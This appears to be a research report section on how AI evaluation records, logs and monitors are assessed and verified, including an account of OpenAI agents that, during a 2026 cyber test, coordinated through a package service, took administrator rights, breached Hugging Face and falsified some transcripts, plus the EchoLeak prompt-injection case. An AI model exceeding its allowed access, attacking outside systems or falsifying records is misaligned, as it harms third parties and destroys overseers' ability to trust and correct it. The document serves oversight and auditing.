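An assessor can correct a doubtful result years later only if somebody kept the records. Several researchers have looked for gaps in existing records, including published model reports, agent logs and the files released with research papers. A gap may mean that the developer kept the record private or that nobody made it. If a model report omits the number of crashed runs, for example, the developer may have a list that an assessor can ask to see. But its harness may never have logged crashes, and then access won't help.

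### Published reports on frontier models

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard mentioned earlier, sets out 28 criteria for good reporting that reviewers can use to score a report. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the reporting separately, then all three met to settle disagreements. They also sent their verdicts to the companies for comment.

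OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. The companies had different gaps. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were partly met by at least one company, so each company could improve by copying the others.

No company met the other seven. Reed and colleagues single out three of these: a sample question, full details of how the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and a statement of what result would prove the conclusion wrong. The missing details about drawing out abilities do the most to weaken an argument from inability, which depends on how good the scaffold was.

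Two examples show how gaps affect a reader's judgement. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test that asks for one correct answer. The test's designers later ran a harder version that asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress, although OpenAI could not have mentioned the difference between the versions because the designers published the harder method only after the report. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores of human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

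Reed and colleagues deliberately chose detailed reports, so these results probably overstate how complete reports are across the industry. The reports also date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they are weak evidence of what the same companies publish now.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) covered far more models in less depth. It scored the documentation of 50 models on 23 kinds of information, giving safety the most weight. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached 80 per cent, while most providers scored below 60. The scoring cost less than $3 in total, so anyone could repeat it with each new release. The study also found 947 different section names in the documentation of five frontier models and 100 models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Usage information alone appeared under 97 names. A reviewer who looks for the wrong name may count published information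 as missing.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes showing such gaps beside the result. Each benchmark would carry a completeness score based on 28 fields and a count of the missing ones, but no grade or ranking. The score would reflect whether the documentation is sufficient to interpret a result, not whether the test was rigorous.

### Tracing claims in the GPT-5 system card

In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues looked for unsupported claims in the system card OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. Two annotators collected 74 claims about the model's abilities and the threats OpenAI had addressed. With a third expert, they then identified 22 safety requirements that these claims seemed meant to satisfy.

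The evidence varied widely between requirements. The requirement on chemical and biological abilities was supported by 29 claims, and the one on fairness by a single benchmark result. OpenAI did not define fairness. For emotional dependence on the model, OpenAI described continuing research but gave no evidence that the requirement had been met. Eight requirements often relied on the same seven claims, so an error in one claim could weaken several safety conclusions.

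For the chemical and biological requirement, Khuu and colleagues drew a diagram connecting each conclusion to its evidence. Half of the evidence concerned safeguards. OpenAI had assessed biological abilities much more thoroughly than chemical ones, which is easy to miss because the system card discusses them together. Much of the sensitive benchmark content and the evaluation code is confidential, so outsiders can see which tests support the argument but often cannot inspect them.

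Khuu and colleagues inferred these 22 requirements; OpenAI did not write them. At least one, that GPT-5 should "maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", looks wrong, because OpenAI treats self-improvement as a dangerous ability to be tracked. Khuu and colleagues suggest interviewing system card authors to check such readings. If OpenAI listed its requirements next to the evidence for each, reviewers would not have to infer them.

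### Solozobov's reconstructability score

Agent logs are closer to the original evidence than published reports. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, a preprint from July, proposes a way to score their reconstructability, the degree to which an outsider can work out from them what happened and why. He defines eight properties of a recorded decision and lists the evidence each one needs:

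| Property | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Tool, arguments, result and the change it caused |
| Permission recoverability | Requested action, verdict, rule applied, on whose authority |
| Monitor visibility | Type of view, exact content shown, the monitor's score |
| Policy-state visibility | Policy version and context in force at the time |
| Responsibility attribution | Agent that acted, originating step, anyone who delegated or approved |
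| Counterfactual replayability | Inputs, random seed or known limits on randomness, a pointer to the run |
| Claim sufficiency | The claim, the properties it depends on, the evidence found for each |
| Evaluation-awareness confounding | Signs of a test in the prompt, signs that the model noticed, its reasoning |

The score for a property is the share of its required evidence that the log contains. A log with an agent's command, arguments and output, but not the resulting change to a file, would score 3/4 for action recoverability. The main overall score is the lowest among the properties a claim depends on, because a detailed list of commands cannot make up for a missing record of what the monitor saw.

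The Evidence Sufficiency Card puts all this on one record for each decision, along with the monitor's score, the permission decision and a list of missing evidence. Solozobov's released software uses a simpler card. It checks a whole log for twelve items, such as the model version, the grader's identity and the errors, and gives each one point if present, half a point if partial and none if missing. The published results are averages of these twelve checks, not scores on the eight properties:

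| Input | Present | Partial | Missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding session from a public data set | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Web research run from a public data set | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Inspect log made with a mock model | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Invented log in Inspect's style | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.833 |

The upper end of the often-quoted range of 0.458 to 0.833 comes from an invented example. Scores for the real inputs range from 0.458 to 0.667, and the highest came from a real harness running a stand-in for a model. The two public logs have the same score but different gaps. The coding session does not identify a grader or monitor, while the web research run has incomplete raw messages and tool calls. An assessor should therefore look at the list of gaps before the score.

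Even the lower scores are somewhat too high, because the person or software doing the scoring supplies two of the twelve items, the purpose of the evaluation and a statement of remaining uncertainty. Without them, both public logs would score 3.5 out of 10, or 0.35. However, the coding session was never part of an evaluation, so it may have had no grader to record. Solozobov stresses that a low score is not a criticism of the people who donated these logs, since they never offered them as safety evidence.

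Solozobov also checked whether the logs would support a counterfactual replay, meaning a rerun of a recorded decision with one condition changed, such as what the monitor could see. No log passed, but none could have, because the software never awards more than "partial" for one of the three items it uses for this check. More informatively, none of the three real inputs fully identified the model version, and none had a complete pointer for re-entering the run. He did not attempt any replays.

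### The monitor-coverage check

Solozobov's software can also block a release if monitor scores are missing. It checks that every agent turn that used a risky tool has a numerical score from a named monitor, and it fails the run if even one turn is unscored. In one invented log of a payments agent, the monitor scored all three risky turns and the run passed. In another, it scored one of three, so coverage was 33 per cent and the run failed. The software listed the two unscored turns, a money transfer and a deletion.

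The team running the check decides which tools count as risky. When Solozobov counted only the two tools that change data, coverage in the failing example fell to zero. A team that counted only the turn the monitor had scored would report 100 per cent coverage, so the record needs to include what the team counted as risky. Passing the check also does not establish the monitor's recall, or even what text the monitor received.

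Another pair of invented logs records the same conversation about a bill, but one log also includes the exact model version, the grader's identity, a monitor and its scores. The fuller log scores 0.667 and passes, while the other scores 0.542 and fails. This shows that the software works as designed, but not that it would catch a real unsafe release.

Solozobov worked alone, and nobody else has validated his lists of required evidence. He has tried the software on logs from only one real harness, Inspect. His results are best read as a demonstration of a method, and they can't show how complete the industry's logs are.

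### Measures of record completeness in "Auditable Agents"

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), on which Solozobov builds, defines measures that compare a log with what an agent did. If an agent took ten actions that matter under a company's rules and the log contains eight, the log's action coverage rate is 80 per cent. If the log has, on average, half of the details needed to reconstruct each of those eight, its record fidelity is 50 per cent. A log can have perfect coverage and almost no fidelity, for example if it lists every database query but omits their text.

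Other measures concern the phases of a run, such as retries, approvals and handovers between agents. One measures the share of phases that appear in the log. Another measures how much activity took place in the missing phases, which is useful because a log that covers 90 per cent of phases could omit a single step or a thousand.

Nian and colleagues also count the share of rules that an auditor can check from the log. If the rule is "a person must approve every email" and the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell whether the agent complied, however many entries it has. The verdict is then "undecidable", which resembles Srivastava's "unresolved". Before a test, a developer can list the rules it will want to check and make sure the log has a field for each fact needed to check them.

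Nian and colleagues did not calculate any of these measures on a real log. For evidence about current practice, they scanned the code of six open-source agent projects for security weaknesses. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them critical. In 64 per cent, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that systems without such basic protection are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

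The argument is plausible but indirect, since a program with an unsafe tool may still log every use of it. The count may also include false alarms. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the scanner on another platform, it reported 680 problems, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them as likely false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that they built the tools behind their evidence, examined no commercial systems, and have not carried out a complete audit.

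In one study, a program that checks and logs each tool call before it runs added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes a second or more to respond. This is some evidence that developers can keep better records without much delay. The program does not record the full chain of agents behind an action, so a developer would need additional records to establish responsibility.

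### What the HarnessSafe researchers disclose

Researchers can save reviewers much of this work by stating what is missing from their own files. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in an appendix to *HarnessSafe*, a benchmark of attacks that persist in an agent's memory or tools. They released all 328 test cases and a row of results for each case in 12 configurations, so readers can recalculate the attack success rates.

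The paper lists what a reader cannot reconstruct. The released execution evidence covers all 328 cases in one configuration and 202 in another. For a third, it consists of 258 folders in a less uniform format. Together these cover about a fifth of the 3,936 results. The other nine configurations have only representative examples. For one configuration, the paper has no verified breakdown of the reasons for 41 exclusions.

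The released files also omit the case-by-case outcomes of an experiment that compared five versions of each attack on 279 cases. They contain only totals for each version. If, for example, the full attack succeeded in 60 cases and a weakened version in five, a reader could not tell whether the weakened version succeeded in any case where the full attack failed.

This statement is unusually useful because an assessor can learn from it what to ask for. But it covers only the released package, so the assessor generally can't tell from it whether the missing execution evidence still exists on the researchers' own computers.

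### Telling an unpublished record from one never made

Reviews of published reports cannot by themselves show whether a record is missing or just unpublished. STREAM partly solves this. When a company withholds sensitive details and explains why, Reed and colleagues count the item as reported if a third party attests to it. If the third party has seen the record, the attestation also shows that the record exists.

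Solozobov's method can show that an item is missing from a particular file. If the file comes straight from the harness, the harness probably did not write the item there, but another system may have recorded it. If somebody edited the file before publishing it, they may have removed the item.

Of these designs, only the measures in "Auditable Agents" could identify unrecorded actions, and only if the auditor has the complete log and an independent list of what the agent did. Nian and colleagues admit that their measure of phases cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that went unrecorded. They suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. An entry such as "approval: not requested" is more informative than an empty field.

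*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains why the list has to be independent. An auditor who reads only records written by the company under audit can't tell whether the company left out a forbidden action, because the records would look the same as if the action had never happened. The auditor needs evidence from another source, such as a gateway that every relevant action must pass through, or a record of the actions' effects.

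A cloud provider's bill might show that a developer started 203 test containers when the harness log lists only 200 runs. An auditor would then know to ask about the other three. The auditor would still need access to the developer's systems to find out whether the harness failed to log those runs or somebody deleted the entries. Investigators have used such access to establish similar facts after incidents.

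In many of the simpler cases, developers could explain a gap in a report by labelling it "not recorded", "recorded but withheld" or "not applicable". An assessor could then request the withheld records and treat gaps labelled "not recorded" as defeaters.

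## What incident investigations found in the records

Investigators who can question staff and request internal data can learn more about missing records than readers of published reports can. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Two reports on the incident appeared on August 26. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) is OpenAI's account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

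The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without direct internet access. Instead, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an internal service that supplies software packages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

### The test settings and the shared credential

OpenAI had deliberately disabled some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, without the products' system prompts, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions. After the incident, OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that a production harness and system prompt could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. The incident is therefore weak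 evidence of how the public products behave, and their good behaviour would have been weak evidence that the test was safe. OpenAI calls the harness ChatGPT's in one passage of its report and Codex's in another, so readers can't be sure which configuration produced the figure.

Network settings varied by workload. Some workloads were supposed to have no internet access, while others could use a controlled cache of web pages or fetch software packages, so a statement such as "OpenAI tests its agents offline" would have been true of only some of them. An accurate configuration record could still have misled a reader by listing "no direct internet access" while agents were reaching the internet through the package service. An assessor needs a log of actual network traffic as well as the settings to discover this.

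The grader's settings also differed from what the agents expected. They inferred from the paper that introduced ExploitGym that the grader would check how they had obtained an answer, but METR understands that OpenAI's version did not. A reader of a safety case who knew only the benchmark's name could make the same mistake and trust a score too much.

The task list also contained a warning, because no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22 per cent) in OpenAI's own tests. These tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. A developer can list the unsolved tasks from ordinary test results and monitor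 runs on them more closely.

Until early July, many workloads logged in to the package service with the same credential, so it could not identify an individual agent. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, after agents had used it to gain administrator rights. Agents still had no identities of their own afterward, and the rebuilt service didn't keep users' activity separate. Agents signed their messages with names they had chosen themselves, and METR had to identify a message's author by searching the transcripts for the action that produced it.

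### Alerts before the discovery

Staff and monitoring tools noticed signs of trouble several times before OpenAI understood what was happening:

| Date | Sign | Response, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None reported |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and its message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
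| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the package service | Staff found that agents had administrator rights, took the service offline and preserved its storage. Cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a security incident | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

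The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, two weeks after the June 27 alert. The tool worked on June 27, and staff identified the message board that day. OpenAI's report says what they decided but not why. It also says that on July 5 and 6 the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the board existed or understand what it meant, although the June responders had already found it. A log that linked the two alerts might have brought the June finding to their attention. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs could have led to an earlier response. It plans to set rules for which signs staff must escalate and who may stop a test.

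Monitor coverage was another weakness. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of written reasoning on internal coding, not on research workloads such as this one. The company says its expanded system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Testing that claim would require replaying the incident.

Preserved records were useful later. OpenAI's timeline now goes back to April 20, almost three months before the discovery, when agents wrote their first known file to the package service. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach, and that the same account and an OpenAI server name had appeared in its investigation. Making that match required records from both companies.

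The monitoring tool's records need checking as well. On July 19 agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't state whether anyone holding those credentials could alter the tool's data, and an assessor would need to know this before relying on the tool's alert history. METR can't answer the question because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response, so OpenAI's account is the only source for the sequence of alerts.

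### What the investigators had to work with

METR's evidence came mainly from two sources. One was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long. The other was a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, split into 1.2 million entries that were mostly file fragments. The investigators could request more data and question researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

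The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions, and OpenAI said recovering them would take too much time and computing power. METR looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, such as in a website's reply, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 200, METR would place step 150 at 14:05.

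To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in long stretches without any, and METR warns that some estimates there may be off by hours. The estimates are accurate enough to show that the attack grew on July 11, but less reliable for establishing which of two agents made a discovery first. METR gives inaccurate times as one possible explanation for a puzzling sequence of events. The harness could have avoided the problem by recording the time of each action.

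When a container reset, the transcript lost the agent's recent activity. METR estimates that resets removed 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board. An unknown share of transcripts also broke off early. Many runs ended together around the start of July 12, including those of all the main attack organisers METR identified, and the investigators don't know why. Inspect logs have a field for the limit that stopped a run. A similar field here might have shown whether the runs reached a limit, crashed, or were stopped by someone.

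The copy of the message board has a weak chain of custody. OpenAI made it on July 20, a week after agents had again obtained administrator rights over the service that stored the board. METR saw agents try to delete messages but found no case in which they succeeded, and it thinks they are unlikely to have materially changed the board. Daily copies stored where the agents could not reach them would have been better evidence.

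### How more transcripts changed the findings

METR originally planned one visit of two days. It made three, and each changed the report:

| Visit | Evidence | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 80 transcripts, later 285, with the full board arriving late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| August 5 and 6 | The same 285 transcripts | A clearer view of the agents' reasoning and kinds of message, but doubts about how well they coordinated |
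| August 15 and 16 | About 1,300 transcripts | A connected account of who organised the work and how the attack developed |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. This was a sensible way to find the most serious actions quickly, but it left out agents that did preparatory work or coordinated others. To measure the gap, METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could match only three of these to agents in its transcripts. A sample this small is compatible with a true share of anywhere from 4 to 48 per cent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and matched 25 per cent. It estimated the true share at roughly 30 per cent after allowing for authors that the search had missed.

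For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. OpenAI had selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the board, so an outsider could understand what the set included. METR sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. METR concludes that its transcripts cover the agents behind "well over 95%" of activity on the board. A sample of 100 with one unexplained message is also consistent with a true figure slightly below 95 per cent, but coverage is clearly better than in the earlier set.

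The investigators could now read messages alongside what their writers and readers were doing at the time. They learned that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others. They also found that agents had falsified some transcripts, which their earlier search for deception had missed. A report published after the first visit would have omitted both facts.

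These checks start from messages on the main board, so they cannot reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages sent through the package service were on this board. METR's impression is consistent with that estimate, but METR did not examine the figure closely.

### AI agents as analysts

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they delegated most of the work to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large part of the data when it drew a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages in total, which were often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the main findings.

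GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. METR noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about and could make harmful behaviour sound more innocent. The investigators found no deliberate lies but doubt they would have noticed one. Using models from another family as analysts would have reduced this particular concern, though those models would have made mistakes of their own.

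Some numbers in METR's report are less certain than they appear, because they come from an AI analyst whose classifications METR did not have time to check in detail. The analyst classified why 100 agents had joined the attack. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' runs. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60 and the solutions for about 30. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader, whereas OpenAI's report emphasises their search for answers. Publishing the 100 classifications with the passages they were based on would let readers judge which account is better.

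The investigators' own records also have gaps. They write that they "no longer recall" some of the searches they ran on their first visit. In another analysis, a model sorted messages by project, but nobody had time to check exactly what text it had received. Because the data stayed at OpenAI, the investigators could not simply rerun the work after leaving. An investigation needs configuration records for its AI analysts, as a safety case does for a monitor.

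### What a falsified transcript means for a safety case

METR found small-scale falsification by agents in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. This figure is probably somewhat low, since METR's search missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways. It is also not a general rate, because these agents were attempting tasks that were often impossible and believed that a grader would read their transcripts.

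A safety case can no longer treat a transcript as proof of what happened just because it came straight from the harness. Write-once storage and hashes do not help if an entry is already false when the harness writes it. Reading a sample of transcripts helps, but it can miss false entries. If 7 per cent of transcripts contained a false entry, a random sample of 20 would include at least one such transcript 77 per cent of the time, but the reader would still have to notice the entry. The cases METR found were obvious, and subtler ones would be harder to find.

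Transcripts are still useful evidence, and most of METR's findings depend on them. METR also found no evidence that the agents had falsified their written reasoning. But where a safety case depends on a particular action, the assessor should also check a log that the agent could not influence, such as the practice server's own log.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with the false entries METR found in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log. But METR guesses that a grader checking an agent's conduct would have used transcripts like the ones METR received. OpenAI could resolve this by identifying the log that each grader and monitor reads and comparing it with METR's copies.

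### Which records each case lacked

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for deciding what an investigator needs. It divides causes into three kinds: system factors, such as training and scaffolding; contextual factors, such as the task and available tools; and cognitive errors, which are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. In the OpenAI incident, training that had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings was a system factor, and the impossible tasks were a contextual factor. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on, which fits the description of a cognitive error in deciding.

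To identify such causes, Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. The two cases had very different gaps:

| Kind of record | OpenAI and Hugging Face | EchoLeak |
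|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Nearly complete transcripts with reasoning, but no times for individual actions and some activity lost | No public logs or reasoning |
| System documentation and access | Both models identified, but investigators could not run the main one | Design of the defences not public |
| Tool information | Service and its weaknesses described, but it did not separate its users | Copilot's access to the inbox known, but not which malicious emails would work |

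For EchoLeak, outsiders cannot tell whether Copilot failed to detect the malicious instructions or detected them and followed them anyway. These faults might need different fixes, so outsiders also cannot judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate. Microsoft may hold the records that would show which fault occurred. In the OpenAI case, by contrast, METR could not recover the lost activity even from inside the company.

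Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an agent's task or tools make a serious incident more likely. Investigators can then see the full logs, while the public report contains a redacted version. METR's work followed roughly this pattern. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the published one.

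The framework would have helped less with the June 27 alert. Its table of useful information covers the agent, the system and the tools, but not what staff knew when an alert arrived, what they decided or why.

Axios reports that two other companies, Anthropic and Meta, said in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic disclosed this on July 30. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

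At least three months therefore passed between the first of these evaluations and the disclosure. To explain the delay, an investigator would need to know when the configuration changed, when an agent first reached a real system, when any alert arrived, and when somebody read it. Those times would suggest whether a weak monitor delayed the first alert or people responded slowly after it arrived.

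A misconfigured test also shows the danger of recording only the intended settings. An engineer who believes a practice network is closed may record it as closed even though it is open. A harness could check for this by trying to reach an outside address before each batch of runs and saving the result. OpenAI now plans automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work as intended.

### What case reports cannot show

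A few incidents can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tests companies ran under similar conditions and how many incidents went undetected or undisclosed. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and METR studied only those that had used the message board. METR notes that agents from other companies have also used improvised message boards, which suggests that the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's models.

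Better records can make a developer look worse. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents. One keeps good logs and detects eight, while the other keeps poor logs and detects two. If both publish everything they find, the developer with good logs will appear to have had four times as many incidents. Before comparing the numbers, an assessor should therefore ask how each developer looked for incidents.

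Hindsight distorts judgements about individual alerts as well. The June 27 alert looks serious now that everyone knows what followed, but OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts its staff received that month or how many were harmless. If only one in 200 came before a serious incident, stopping the test after every such alert would have interrupted 199 harmless tests for each dangerous one. That might still be worthwhile for cyberattack tests, but nobody can judge that without a log that includes the harmless alerts.

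Finally, OpenAI, the company under investigation, influenced what outsiders could learn. It set the period METR examined, supplied the data, and could redact non-public information. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that while drafting it considered that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting investigators again, though it stands by its findings.

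## How the records are verified

METR reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face from transcripts that OpenAI selected and supplied. An assessor who depends on a developer in this way needs checks that don't rely solely on the developer's word. Each check can verify only a narrow claim. For example, a hash recorded in March can show that nobody has edited a transcript since then, but it can't show whether a monitor ever examined it.

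### Tamper-evident logs

An assessor can use hashes to check whether stored transcripts have changed, as forensic examiners do with copied files. For a log with many entries, engineers can use a Merkle tree to combine all the hashes into one.

Suppose a log has four entries:

1. 14:03:10, agent scans the practice network
2. 14:03:40, agent connects to an outside address
3. 14:04:05, monitor raises an alert
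4. 14:09:20, engineer closes the alert

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so suppose these entries have the two-digit hashes 14, 62, 35 and 80. The tree combines neighbouring hashes in pairs, in this example by adding three times the left hash to seven times the right one and keeping the last two digits. The first pair gives 3 × 14 + 7 × 62 = 476, so its combined hash is 76. The second pair gives 665, so its combined hash is 65. Combining 76 and 65 gives 683, so the number at the top of the tree, called the root, is 83.

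Someone later changes entry 2 to "agent connects to the practice server", which has the hash 19:

| Level of the tree | Original log | Altered log |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 14, 62, 35, 80 | 14, 19, 35, 80 |
| Pairs | 76, 65 | 75, 65 |
| Root | 83 | 80 |

An assessor who kept the original root of 83 can tell that the log has changed. If the original lower-level hashes also survive, the assessor can trace the change to the first pair and then to entry 2. Tracing a change in a log with a million entries takes about 20 steps.

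A forger could defeat the two-digit version by trying about 100 wordings until one had the hash 62. With a real function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

The tree also lets a developer prove that one entry belongs to the log without revealing the others, which is useful when those contain customers' data. To check entry 2, the assessor needs only its text and the hashes 14 and 65. But if an entry could contain only "approved" or "rejected", anyone could hash both words and see which matches. Engineers prevent this by adding random characters to each entry before hashing it.

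An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Suppose the log has four entries and a root of 83, and then gains four more entries with a combined hash of 27. The new root is 38, the last two digits of 3 × 83 + 7 × 27 = 438. An assessor who has the old root asks for the new entries' combined hash, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published root. If someone had altered entry 2, the altered log's root would be 29 instead of 38.

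The logging service digitally signs the root and the time with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that key. But a developer that holds the log, the secret key and the only copy of the root could alter an entry, rebuild the tree and sign the new root. The service therefore has to send the root to an outsider before anyone has a reason to change the log. If it sends a root every hour, someone has at most an hour to alter an entry undetected. Assessors should also compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest developer could keep two versions of the log and show them to different people.

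As with write-once storage, hashing doesn't detect an entry that was false when it was written, because the entry gets a valid hash and passes every later check. It also doesn't detect events that nobody logged, since they have no hash to check.

### Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

A developer could also test the wrong model and preserve the log perfectly. Attestation, a signed statement of which code ran on which data, addresses this problem. It usually relies on a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and stops even the machine's owner from interfering with the program inside.

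*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for AI tests. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a hash of the image together with that key. The model developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published image. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions, so that only the enclave can read them. After the test, the enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, code and data to the result, and publishes it in an append-only log.

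Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran three benchmarks on a small version of Llama 3.1. Generating 100,000 tokens in the enclave cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), or about 48 times as much. In the detailed results, using a conventional processor instead of a GPU multiplies the cost by 21.7, and the enclave multiplies it by another 2.2. The paper's introduction gives only the first factor. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU.

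The researchers had to compress the model to fit in the enclave's limited memory. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, while the full model scored 58.9 per cent on the GPU. An attestation can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in enclaves to reduce the extra cost to about five times that of ordinary GPU use. Progress has been modest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions a trial on Nvidia GPUs of this kind, run by OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

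Users of attestation have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same test on several makers' hardware helps, because a correct result needs only one sound enclave. But it also increases the risk of a leak, since any broken enclave can expose the model or the questions.

In agent tests, the attestation would not cover anything that runs outside the enclave, which might include the 50 practice networks in the earlier example. The prototype releases only a single overall result, so an assessor could confirm which model and grader produced a success rate of 3 per cent but could not read the transcripts to find out how many runs had crashed. If the attestation included the root of a Merkle tree of the transcripts, the assessor could use it to check copies supplied by the developer. The assessor would still need the log of every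 run to find out whether the developer repeated the test and published only the best result.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without trusting a hardware maker or learning anything else about the secret data involved. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* to show that a model with a given hash produced given answers, without revealing the model.

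The method was impractical for large models. For a language model with only 250,000 parameters, proving the generation of one token took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and needed a 219-gigabyte key. Proofs for a 100-token answer would take one computer more than three days if made one after another, though several computers could share the work. Checking a proof took only 2.69 seconds. A year later, Schnabl and colleagues still described this approach as orders of magnitude slower.

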